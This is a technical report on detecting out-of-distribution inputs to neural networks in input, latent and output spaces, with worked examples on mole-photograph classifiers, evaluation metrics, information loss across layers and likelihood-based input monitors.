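# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs in input, latent and output spaces

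## Distribution shift and the three places to look for it

A neural network works best on inputs that resemble its training examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that differ from those examples, so that a person or a fallback system can step in before anyone acts on the network's answer. Engineers can look for such inputs in the raw data, in the intermediate values the network computes, or in its answer.

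Software that classifies photographs of moles as benign or malignant provides a simple example of distribution shift. Surgeons often mark suspicious moles with violet ink, which then appears in the photographs. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe on 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, each photographed with and without ink. The network correctly classified 84.1% of the benign moles as benign without ink but only 45.8% with it, raising false diagnoses of melanoma from 17 to 58. Cropping out the ink increased the share correctly classified to 97.2%.

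The ink was probably not new to that network. The researchers suspect that many melanomas in its training set carried markings and that it had learned to associate ink with melanoma. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, avoided this problem by training mole classifiers only on photographs free of ink, rulers and colour charts. Accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower on photographs with black ink and 20 points lower on those with purple ink. Some of the drop may be due to differences between the moles, because the photographs with ink show different moles from those without. The 2019 comparison avoided this by using the same moles, photographed twice.

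### From pixels to probabilities

We call the input *x*. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 150,528 numbers. A stroke of ink covering 2% of the picture changes about 3,000 of them. The input space is the set of all possible lists of this length.

The network's layers transform *x* step by step. Early layers mostly respond to simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour, and later layers to combinations of these. The activations at a hidden layer are *h* = *e*(*x*), where *e* is all the layers up to that point, and the space of possible *h* is the latent space. In ResNet-18, a common image network that Anthony and colleagues used for their main tests, the last hidden layer holds 512 numbers. The ink, a violet stroke in a known place in the picture, changes some of these numbers, and its effect is mixed with the effects of everything else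 in the picture.

The rest of the network, *c*, turns *h* into logits, *z* = *c*(*h*), one raw score for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, *p* = softmax(*z*):

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a benign mole without ink gets a logit of 2.0 for "benign" and 0.5 for "malignant". The softmax gives a probability of 0.18 that it is malignant. If ink changes the logits to 1.0 and 3.0, the probability rises to 0.88. Logits, probabilities and the predicted label all belong to the output space. A doctor who reads only "88% malignant" cannot tell this case from a real melanoma with the same probability, though the ink would be obvious in the photograph.

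The border between latent and output space is a matter of convention. Here the last hidden layer, just before the logits, counts as latent space. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, drew the same line, calling a detection method "confidence-based" if it uses the output layer and "feature-based" if it does not. Two years later Anthony and colleagues moved the last hidden layer to the confidence-based side. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, sort monitors by whether they use a network's inputs, internal representations or outputs, and list truncating activations in the last hidden layer under internal representations. So a claim that feature-based methods beat confidence-based ones can refer to different methods in different papers.

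### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between training and use in the joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) from which inputs *x* and their correct labels *y* are drawn. This distribution factors into *p*(*x*), how often each input occurs, and *p*(*y*|*x*), how likely each label is given that input.

In a covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes while *p*(*y*|*x*) stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then run at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian". A semantic shift introduces classes that were absent in training. For example, if a dog crosses the road in front of a car whose vision network has no class for dogs, any class the network assigns to it will be wrong.

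Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, formally define semantic shift as a change in *p*(*y*|*x*) while *p*(*x*) stays the same, the reverse of covariate shift. A shift that strictly fits this definition can hardly happen, since a new class nearly always brings new images. Their experiments separate the two kinds of shift more convincingly than the definition does. For covariate shift, they test networks on corrupted or artistic versions of the classes in ImageNet, a large image collection. For semantic shift, they use carefully chosen classes that the networks never trained on.

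Papers use these terms differently. Ferreira and colleagues call the dog a "novelty" and keep "semantic shift" for known objects in an unfamiliar form, such as people in winter coats when the training pictures were taken in summer. *COOkeD* (2025) treats covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution (ID), on the grounds that a classifier should cope with them. This report follows the wider usage, in which OOD covers both kinds of shift. Whether a shift is covariate or semantic also depends on the labels. Anthony and colleagues class ink on skin as a covariate shift because it doesn't change whether a mole is benign or malignant. They class ink on a pill as a semantic shift because their pill classifier labels defects by type and has no label for ink.

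Occlusions, where something covers part of the object or scene, usually don't change the correct label, so they count as covariate shift. However, an occlusion can also hide what the label depends on. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026), which maps the ink in a public collection of skin images, records marks on the surrounding skin, on hair and on the lesion itself. If ink covers the part of a mole needed for a diagnosis, *p*(*y*|*x*) changes, because the mole is as malignant as before but nobody can tell that from the image.

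An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model err. The correct label normally stays the same, as it does under other covariate shifts, so *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) lists adversarial changes among them. Ferreira and colleagues give adversarial examples a separate category because an attacker chooses the changes to suit a particular network, which does not happen in a natural shift such as nightfall.

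Researchers also grade OOD inputs by their distance from the training data. For a mole classifier, a mole photographed next to a small ruler is near-OOD and a photograph of a bus is far-OOD.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

A detector consists of an OOD score *s*(*x*), a single number for each input, and a threshold *τ*. It raises an alarm when *s*(*x*) is greater than *τ*. Many papers give high scores to normal inputs instead, which reverses the inequality. Jaziri and colleagues describe detection as a hypothesis test on a single sample, with the null hypothesis that *x* comes from the training distribution. Engineers can set *τ* before deployment, using ID data held back from training.

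Some invented scores show how researchers grade a detector. Suppose detectors A and B both give twenty ordinary mole photographs the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. Detector A gives five photographs with ink the scores 14.5, 17.5, 19.5, 22 and 30, and detector B gives the same five 18.1, 18.3, 18.5, 18.6 and 18.8.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect detector. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made it a standard measure for this task. Twenty ordinary photographs and five inked ones give 100 pairs of one inked and one ordinary photograph. Under detector A, the inked photographs outscore 14, 17, 19, 20 and 20 of the ordinary ones, which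 makes 90 pairs and an AUROC of 0.90. Under detector B, each inked photograph outscores 18 ordinary ones, which also makes 90 pairs and an AUROC of 0.90.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Here, that means accepting 19 of the 20 ordinary photographs, so the detector flags any score above 19, and the ordinary photograph that scores 20 is a false alarm. Detector A misses two of the five inked photographs, those scoring 14.5 and 17.5, so its FPR95 is 40%. Detector B misses all five, so its FPR95 is 100%.

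| Detector | AUROC | FPR95: OOD inputs accepted when 95% of ID inputs pass | Reversed FPR95: ID inputs flagged when 95% of OOD inputs are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 40% | 30% |
| B | 0.90 | 100% | 10% |

Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the threshold an operator has set. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) criticise the field for giving the threshold so little thought. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, similarly notes that a deployed detector works at only one threshold.

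The last column of the table can mislead because papers define FPR95 in two ways. This report uses the definition in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). Other papers, including *OOD-RL-Bench*, set the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD inputs and then count false alarms. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found that papers cite one another while switching between the two definitions without saying so. Under the second definition, detector A needs a threshold of 14 to catch all five inked photographs and wrongly flags six ordinary ones, while detector B needs a threshold of 18 and wrongly flags two, so B is better by that measure.

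Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are. If one photograph in a thousand has ink on it, then in a set of 100,000, detector A at the threshold of 19 catches 60 of the 100 inked photographs and raises about 5,000 false alarms. Roughly one alarm in 84 is real. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned about this weakness of AUROC when they proposed using it.

### One input or a whole batch

Some shifts can't be detected by scoring inputs one at a time and comparing each score with a threshold. For example, if a network for eye disease is trained on images from patients of both sexes and then used in a clinic that sees only women, every photograph from the clinic is typical of the training data, yet the distribution has changed. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, studied such subgroup shifts in about 130,000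 photographs of the retina. Their network's sensitivity to treatable disease ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 between ethnic groups, so a change in who comes to the clinic can change how many cases the network misses.

To detect this kind of shift, an analyst collects a batch of new inputs and applies a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two batches come from the same distribution. Larger batches make a shift easier to detect because random variation averages out. If a shift moves the average of some measurement by 0.3 standard deviations, a single image gives almost no sign of it, but the mean of 100 images varies by only about 0.1 standard deviations, so the shift is three times the noise. When Koch and colleagues simulated a change in the mix of image quality, their best test detected it in 14% of trials with 10 images, 81% with 100 and all trials with 500.

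Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, found a similar result in hospital records used to predict sepsis. Their drift score separated batches from the original hospital from those of another hospital with an AUROC of 0.82 for batches of 25 patients and 1.00 for batches of 100 or more. At the alarm threshold they had fixed beforehand, however, the score caught every shifted batch only when batches had at least 500 patients, which is another case of a perfect ranking with a poorly placed threshold. Batch tests are also slow, since hundreds of patients may pass through before the alarm. They are also poor at detecting single unusual inputs, since one strange photograph among 500 normal ones will rarely change the result.

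### Detection in use

Without detection, a classifier tends to give wrong answers without warning. The softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, leaving none for "none of these". When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, the average probability of its chosen digit was 91%. According to Afdideh and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 medical devices with machine learning by June 2026. A wrong answer from one of these devices can affect a patient's care. Engineers argue for the safety of autonomous vehicles and robots only within stated operating conditions, called the "operational design domain". Hodge and colleagues see OOD detection as the way to notice when a system has left that domain.

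Hodge and colleagues point out that designers often cannot anticipate what will turn out to be OOD, so building a detector for each shift on a list would be easier but would miss some shifts. The shifts they name include blurred cameras, fog heavier than the designers allowed for, and cars built for American roads that end up in Britain. Hospital records do not help with the inked photographs, because the ink appears only in the pictures.

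A detector that works on one artefact may fail on another, and its performance depends heavily on which of the three spaces it uses. On photographs of moles with rulers beside them, Anthony and Kamnitsas measured an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance, for the network's highest class probability, and 0.77 for a score from an early hidden layer of the same network.

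## Why a shift can show in one space and not in another

A network's layers discard much of the input, and a shift that affects only the discarded part cannot be detected from later layers. This may be why rulers beside moles were easier to detect from the early hidden layer than from the highest class probability. Detectors that use hidden layers or outputs still often beat detectors that use raw pixels, even though layers cannot add information about the input. This can happen because a space may contain plenty of information about a shift that a given score doesn't use well.

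### Many inputs, one representation

The simplest layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, *h* = *Wx*. If *x* has 500 numbers and *h* has 20, there are at least 480 independent directions *v* for which *Wv* = 0. Moving the input along any of them changes nothing:

$$W(x+v) = Wx + Wv = Wx$$

Adding a vector *v* along a null direction of a layer to the layer's input leaves its output *h* unchanged. Everything after the layer depends only on *h*, so the logits, the probabilities and the predicted label also stay the same, however long *v* is.

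Other common operations also map different inputs to the same output. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so −1 and −5 both become 0. The softmax gives the same result when every logit rises by the same amount, so the logits (1, 3) and (11, 13) both produce probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. The predicted label depends only on which logit is largest.

ResNet-18 reduces a photograph's 150,528 numbers to 512. Small enough changes to a given photograph along at least 150,016 independent directions leave all 512 unchanged. These directions differ between photographs because the input determines which values the ReLU sets to zero.

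It is easy to construct a shift that disappears when a detection method compresses its input. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) acknowledged this in *Failing Loudly* about every such method they tested, but speculated that these shifts would be extremely rare unless an adversary designed them. That would be reasonable if layers discarded directions at random, but training pushes a network to keep what helps it tell the training classes apart and does nothing to preserve the rest.

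*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) illustrates this with two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label depends only on the sign of *x*₁, apart from a little noise. The input (1, 1000) is a thousand standard deviations from anything in the training data, but a classifier can ignore *x*₂ without losing accuracy on that data, and it then treats (1, 1000) exactly like (1, 0). *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) gives a similar example with images. A network that recognises dogs only by their heads can confidently classify anything that slightly resembles a dog's head as a dog.

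The problem is worst when all the training images come from one domain. If every training image is an X-ray, the features that mark an image as an X-ray do not help the network tell one disease from another. Yang, Kar and colleagues proved in *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) that, under ideal conditions, a network trained this way keeps no information about the domain. The proof assumes that domain features are statistically independent of class features and that training compresses the input as far as the task allows, which real training may not do. Still, their networks trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits, which look very different from medical images.

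A follow-up paper, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), measured the "effective rank" of the 2,048-dimensional last hidden layer, which is roughly the number of directions in which its activations vary appreciably. On six of eight single-domain collections, including tissue slides and satellite images, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. On photographs of rocks, it was about 62 times the number of classes, because rocks of the same class look very different. How much a network discards therefore depends on its training data as well as its architecture.

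Whether a shift shows in a given space also depends on the training task. In the same study, DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network trained without labels on varied images, had an FPR95 of only 1.09% on images from other domains but 81.21% on unseen classes from the same domain, because its training had not covered the fine distinctions between those classes.

### The data processing inequality

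The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. If *P* is the distribution of ID inputs and *Q* that of OOD inputs, it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A \, |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

where *A* ranges over all sets of inputs. We can read *A* as the set of inputs that a detector flags. Then *Q*(*A*) is the share of OOD inputs it catches and *P*(*A*) is its false alarm rate, so the total variation distance is the largest gap between the two that any detector can achieve. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if some detector can separate them perfectly.

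The total variation distance also equals one minus the area where the two density curves overlap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for this overlap when both distributions are normal with the same spread. If their means are *δ* standard deviations apart, the overlap is 2Φ(−*δ*/2), where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *t*. At *δ* = 4, the overlap is 0.046 and the distance is 0.954.

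The data processing inequality says that this distance cannot grow when both distributions pass through the same map *g*:

$$\mathrm{TV}(g(P),\, g(Q)) \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Here *g*(*P*) is the distribution of *g*(*x*) when *x* comes from *P*. A detector with access to *x* can compute *g*(*x*) and flag exactly the same inputs as any detector that works on *g*(*x*). The best detector on *x* is therefore at least as good as the best detector on *g*(*x*).

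The same argument applies to AUROC. The best possible AUROC on raw inputs is at least as high as on a hidden layer, which is at least as high as on the output. The best AUROC stays the same from one space to the next when the map between them loses no information about the shift, for example when the map is reversible.

*Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) surveys stronger results, in which the distance after a map is at most a fixed fraction of the distance before it. Such bounds exist for many maps that add noise. An ordinary layer adds no noise, and two inputs with different outputs remain perfectly distinguishable, so no fraction below one holds for every shift. The layer may erase one shift completely and fully preserve another.

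### Why later spaces often work better anyway

The ideal detector computes the likelihood ratio *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), which measures how much more probable an input *x* is under the OOD distribution *q* than under the ID distribution *p*. Nobody knows *q* in advance, so engineers use generic scores instead, such as distance from the training data, low confidence, or low density *p*(*x*). The density changes with the coordinates used to describe *x*. A layer cannot add information about a shift, but it can remove irrelevant variation, which can make a generic score work better.

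Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, states the difficulty precisely for the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations an input lies from the training mean, allowing for correlations. If the OOD data differ from the ID data only by a shift *Δ* in the mean, and both have covariance matrix *Σ*, the AUROC depends on the length of *Σ*<sup>−1/2</sup>*Δ* and not on its direction. Fitting a detector to ID data alone gives no information about the direction in which the OOD data differ, so the detector weights all directions equally and includes the noise from each.

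That noise can hide a shift in a single coordinate. With *d* independent coordinates of unit variance, the squared distance of an ID input from its mean averages *d*, with a standard deviation of √(2*d*). Moving one coordinate by *δ* adds *δ*² to the average. A shift of *δ* = 4 therefore adds 16, which is 2.5 standard deviations with 20 coordinates but only 0.5 with 500. If a photograph's 150,528 values were independent, one of them would have to move by 23 standard deviations to raise the average squared distance by one standard deviation. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the real figure differs, but irrelevant variation makes a small change harder to detect in the same way.

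Limited data add to the problem. A covariance matrix has 210 distinct entries to estimate for 20 coordinates, 125,250 for 500 coordinates, and about 11.3 billion for the photograph. This fits the results of Rabanser and colleagues, who tested batches of small images and found that softmax outputs revealed shifts more often than raw pixels did.

### An example with 500 coordinates

In a made-up classification problem with two equally common classes, each input has 500 independent, normally distributed coordinates with unit variance. The first coordinate has mean +4 for one class and −4 for the other. The other 499 have mean 0 for both classes and carry no information about the class.

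The hidden layer keeps the first 20 coordinates. The output is *p* = sigmoid(8*x*₁), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) is the two-class version of the softmax. The factor of 8 makes *p* exactly the probability of the positive class, because the logarithm of the ratio between the two class densities is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x_1+4)^2 - (x_1-4)^2\right] = 8x_1$$

No classifier could do better on this problem. It errs on about 3 inputs in 100,000.

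In the input and hidden spaces, the OOD score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean,

$$s_d(x) = \min\{(x_1-4)^2,\,(x_1+4)^2\} + \sum_{i=2}^{d} x_i^2$$

with *d* = 500 for the input and *d* = 20 for the hidden layer. The detector has the true means and variances, so it does not suffer from limited data. At the output, the score is low confidence, 1 − max(*p*, 1 − *p*). Confidence rises with |*x*₁|, so this score treats inputs with small |*x*₁| as the most suspicious.

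The distance scores are sums of many independent terms and so roughly normal. If ID scores have mean *m*₀ and variance *v*₀, and OOD scores have mean *m*₁ and variance *v*₁, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1-m_0}{\sqrt{v_0+v_1}}\right)$$

For in-distribution inputs, *m*₀ = *d* and *v*₀ = 2*d*. Moving one coordinate a distance *δ* from its nearest class mean gives *m*₁ = *d* + *δ*² and *v*₁ = 2*d* + 4*δ*².

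**Shift A** moves one of the discarded coordinates, say the hundredth, by 12. The mean input score rises from 500 to 644 and its variance from 1,000 to 1,576, so the AUROC is Φ(144/√2576) = Φ(2.84) = 0.998. The hidden layer and the output do not depend on the hundredth coordinate, so scores computed from either have an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

**Shift B** moves the first coordinate to mean 8, which is 4 beyond the positive class. In the input space, the AUROC is Φ(16/√2064) = Φ(0.35) = 0.64. In the hidden layer, the mean scores still differ by 16 but there is much less noise, so the AUROC rises to Φ(16/√144) = Φ(1.33) = 0.91. At the output, an OOD input looks more suspicious than an ID input only if its |*x*₁| is smaller. The difference between two independent unit-variance normal variables has a standard deviation of √2, so the AUROC is Φ((4 − 8)/√2) = Φ(−2.83) = 0.002.

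**Shift C** moves the mean of the first coordinate to 0, halfway between the classes. The distance formula for *δ* does not apply directly, because the nearest class mean now depends on the sign of *x*₁. The first term of the score becomes (|*x*₁| − 4)², which has a mean of 10.6 and a variance of 12.5, compared with 1 and 2 for ID inputs. The AUROC is Φ(9.6/√2010.5) = Φ(0.21) = 0.58 at the input and Φ(9.6/√90.5) = Φ(1.01) = 0.84 at the hidden layer. At the output, an OOD input has a larger |*x*₁| than an ID input with probability of about 2Φ(−2.83) = 0.005, so the AUROC is 0.995.

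| Shift | Input: distance over 500 coordinates | Hidden layer: distance over 20 coordinates | Output: low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a discarded coordinate moves by 12 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B: the first coordinate moves to mean 8 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.002 |
| C: the first coordinate moves to mean 0 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.995 |

The normal approximation is slightly inaccurate for 20 coordinates, where the exact values for B and C are closer to 0.92 and 0.85. No column is best for all three shifts.

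Shift B gets such a low AUROC at the output because confidence measures distance from the class boundary, not closeness to the training data. A typical ID input has *x*₁ = 4 or −4 and a probability of about 10<sup>−14</sup> for the wrong class. A typical input under shift B has *x*₁ = 8 and a probability of about 10<sup>−28</sup>. It is far from the training data, but it is also further from the boundary than a typical ID input, so it looks more in-distribution by this score.

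Reversing the score, so that high confidence flags an input as out-of-distribution, would raise the AUROC for shift B from 0.002 to 0.998 but lower it for shift C from 0.995 to 0.005. An engineer who doesn't know which shift to expect has no basis for choosing between the original score and the reversed one.

An AUROC far below 0.5 can also result from a badly built test. Balachandran found an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents where memos served as the OOD class. The network had trained on memos, and the detector's reference data included them, so it correctly classed them as in-distribution. After retraining without memos, the AUROC was 0.911.

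### Information that is gone and information that is swamped

The hidden activations have exactly the same distribution with and without shift A. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore 0, and no score computed from the hidden layer or any later layer can detect the shift. It can only be detected in an earlier space or with a different network.

Under shift B, however, both the hidden layer and the output preserve *x*₁, since it can be recovered from the exact value of *p*. The total variation distance is therefore the same in all three spaces, and the differences between 0.64, 0.91 and 0.002 come entirely from the scores. In the input space, noise from 499 irrelevant coordinates swamps the signal. The output has little noise, but its score treats low confidence as the sign of a shift, and the shifted inputs tend to get higher confidence.

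A better score can recover such a signal. At the output, one option is the distance from the logit, 8*x*₁, to the nearer of its two usual values, 32 and −32. This gives an AUROC of 0.995 for shift B and 0.991 for shift C, but still 0.5 for shift A. In the input space, using the largest deviation in any single coordinate instead of the sum of all squared deviations raises the AUROC for shift B from 0.64 to about 0.85, without any knowledge of which coordinate will move. However, the largest deviation is worse at detecting diffuse shifts. If all 500 coordinates move by 0.4, its AUROC is only about 0.66, compared with 0.95 for the sum.

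Rounding can erase information that was previously only swamped. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the sigmoid to exactly 1 once the logit exceeds about 17. About 97% of ID inputs and nearly all inputs under shift B then have a confidence of exactly 1. With ties counted as half, the AUROC for shift B rises from 0.002 to 0.49, so reversing the score no longer helps detect the shift, even though the logits still differ.

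Nobody can calculate the total variation distance between two sets of activations in a real network, so researchers instead train a classifier on activations labelled as ID or OOD. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call this classifier an oracle because it learns from OOD examples that a working detector would not have. They attribute the oracle's remaining errors to "indistinguishable" features, meaning that the activations no longer contain the information needed to tell ID from OOD. They attribute much of the gap between the oracle and an ordinary detector to irrelevant features, which corresponds to swamping.

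Less useful directions can swamp those that reveal a shift. Keeping only the directions most useful for a particular OOD collection raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average across four networks trained on ImageNet. But directions chosen for one collection made detection worse on others, so this approach does not suit a detector that must handle unknown shifts. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly warns that a few dimensions can separate ID from OOD data very widely and still lack information needed to characterise the OOD data fully.

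Balachandran found the same kind of gap in text, using a network that had not trained on posts about Mac hardware. A linear classifier given labelled examples separated those posts from familiar topics with an AUROC of 0.88, while the best of three detectors fitted to only in-distribution data reached 0.60.

A successful oracle proves that the information is there, but an oracle can also fail when the information is present. Li and colleagues used a linear classifier, which needs a single direction along which OOD inputs score higher than ID ones. Shift C has no such direction because the OOD inputs lie between the two classes. A linear oracle would therefore have an AUROC of 0.5, even though |*x*₁| separates OOD from ID inputs almost perfectly. The errors that Li and colleagues call irreducible are thus irreducible only for linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might remove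 some of them.

The single-domain networks seem to fall between the two cases. Yang and colleagues derived limits on how well several common distance and confidence scores can work when both ID and OOD activations are almost flat outside the directions that separate the classes. They do not claim that every possible score would fail. In their 2026 measurements, OOD images had more activation on average than ID images outside those directions in 38 of 40 train-and-test splits. This means that training had left some trace of the shift in the hidden layer, although individual images may still be hard to separate.

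## Detecting shift in the raw input

When a network's layers discard the evidence of a shift, a detector has to use the raw input. Such a detector, called an input monitor, usually relies on a separate model trained on the network's training inputs without their labels. Irrelevant variation in the raw input can hide a shift or even make a score rank inputs in the wrong order.

### Density, reconstruction and denoising

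The oldest approach fits a probability density *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) to the training inputs and flags inputs where the density, also called the likelihood, is low:

$$s(x) = -\log p_\theta(x)$$

Training adjusts the parameters *θ* to make the training inputs as likely as possible. Neural density models compute the density in different ways. PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the values before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible function *f* that turns an image into a vector *z* with a standard normal distribution. Its log density is

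$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

where the last term, the volume term, corrects for how much *f* stretches or squeezes the space around *x*. Papers usually report −log₂ *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) divided by the number of values in the image. Fewer of these "bits per dimension" mean a higher likelihood.

A second approach compresses the input and reconstructs it. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes an input into a short code and expands the code into a reconstruction *r*(*x*). The score is the reconstruction error:

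$$s(x) = \lVert x - r(x) \rVert$$

An autoencoder's reconstruction error reveals unusual values only in the directions that its code leaves out. Suppose the training data are pairs of nearly equal numbers, and the code stores only each pair's average. The autoencoder reconstructs (3, 3.1) as (3.05, 3.05), an error of 0.07, and (3, −3) as (0, 0), an error of 4.2. But it reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly, even if no training value was above 10.

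Diffusion models offer a third approach. Engineers train a denoiser *D*<sub>σ</sub> to recover clean training inputs from copies with added noise of standard deviation *σ*. To score a new input, they add noise, remove it with the denoiser and measure the distance *d* between the result and the original, averaging over *N* noise levels:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d\big(x,\; D_{\sigma_i}(x + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i)\big), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

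If the training data are single numbers from a standard normal distribution, the best denoiser divides the noisy number by 1 + *σ*². With *σ* = 1, it returns 0.25 on average for an input of 0.5, and 2.5 for an input of 5, which is a much larger change. With *σ* = 0.1, it returns 4.95 for the input of 5, so too little noise makes the shift hard to detect.

The best denoiser satisfies *D*<sub>σ</sub>(*y*) = *y* + *σ*²∇log *p*<sub>σ</sub>(*y*), where *p*<sub>σ</sub> is the density of the noisy training data. Denoising therefore moves an input towards higher density, and moves it further where the log density rises more steeply.

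### House numbers that looked more normal than the training images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that good density models can give unfamiliar images a high likelihood, although researchers had long expected a low one. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They also trained it on pictures of clothes and tested it on handwritten digits.

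| Training images | Bits per dimension, ID test images | Bits per dimension, OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits. Glow's log density was higher for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 test photographs by this amount on average, which corresponds to a density ratio of about 10<sup>994</sup>. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, which only approximates the likelihood, also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

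Glow still assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers when it was rebuilt so that its volume term was the same for every image. The volume term had seemed to be the cause because, in the original model, it outweighed the other term, log *p<sub>z</sub>*(*f*(*x*)), which was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be.

They argue that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation. Under a normal density with variance *σ*², data with the same mean but variance *v* have an average log density equal to a constant minus *v*/(2*σ*²), so less varied data have a higher likelihood. SVHN had lower variance than CIFAR-10 in all three colour channels. Fading images towards grey also raised their likelihood, and images of a single uniform colour were the most likely of those tested, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

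### Correcting for complexity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the failure to the complexity of the inputs. In most images, neighbouring pixels have similar values. A density model learns this regularity from almost any collection of photographs, and a smooth image fits it especially well, whatever it shows. Their remedy subtracts an estimate of complexity, such as the number of bits *L*(*x*) that an ordinary image compressor needs to store the image:

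$$s(x) = -\log_2 p_\theta(x) - L(x)$$

For example, suppose a compressor needs 4.5 bits per dimension for a typical CIFAR-10 photograph and 3.0 for a typical house number. Subtracting these from Glow's negative log-likelihoods gives corrected scores of 3.46 − 4.5 = −1.04 for the photograph and 2.39 − 3.0 = −0.61 for the house number. The house number now has the higher score, which indicates that it is more likely to be out-of-distribution.

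A compressor that stores *x* in *L*(*x*) bits implicitly gives it a probability of about 2<sup>−*L*(*x*)</sup>. The corrected score is therefore a likelihood ratio between a general image model and the model of the training data. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) instead trains the general model, *p*<sub>0</sub>, on randomly perturbed training inputs:

$$s(x) = \log p_0(x) - \log p_\theta(x)$$

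*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains the idea by splitting the input into background and foreground. Perturbation is supposed to destroy the foreground but leave the background statistics mostly intact. Both models then give the background about the same likelihood, so it cancels in the ratio and only the foreground affects the score. On DNA sequences, the ratio improved the AUROC to 0.755 and made the score less dependent on how often the bases G and C occur, a background statistic. An AUROC of 0.755 still leaves many errors, and the method works only if the perturbation destroys the features that distinguish OOD inputs.

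Diffusion models have the same weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity strongly affects how much low noise levels contribute to the likelihood. It also corrects the likelihood with a ratio.

### Typical inputs and likely inputs

The input with the highest density can be one that almost never occurs. If 3,072 numbers are independent and standard normal, their joint density is highest when all of them are zero, yet nearly all samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55 away from that point. The log density at zero is 0.72 bits per dimension higher than at a typical sample, two-thirds of the gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10.

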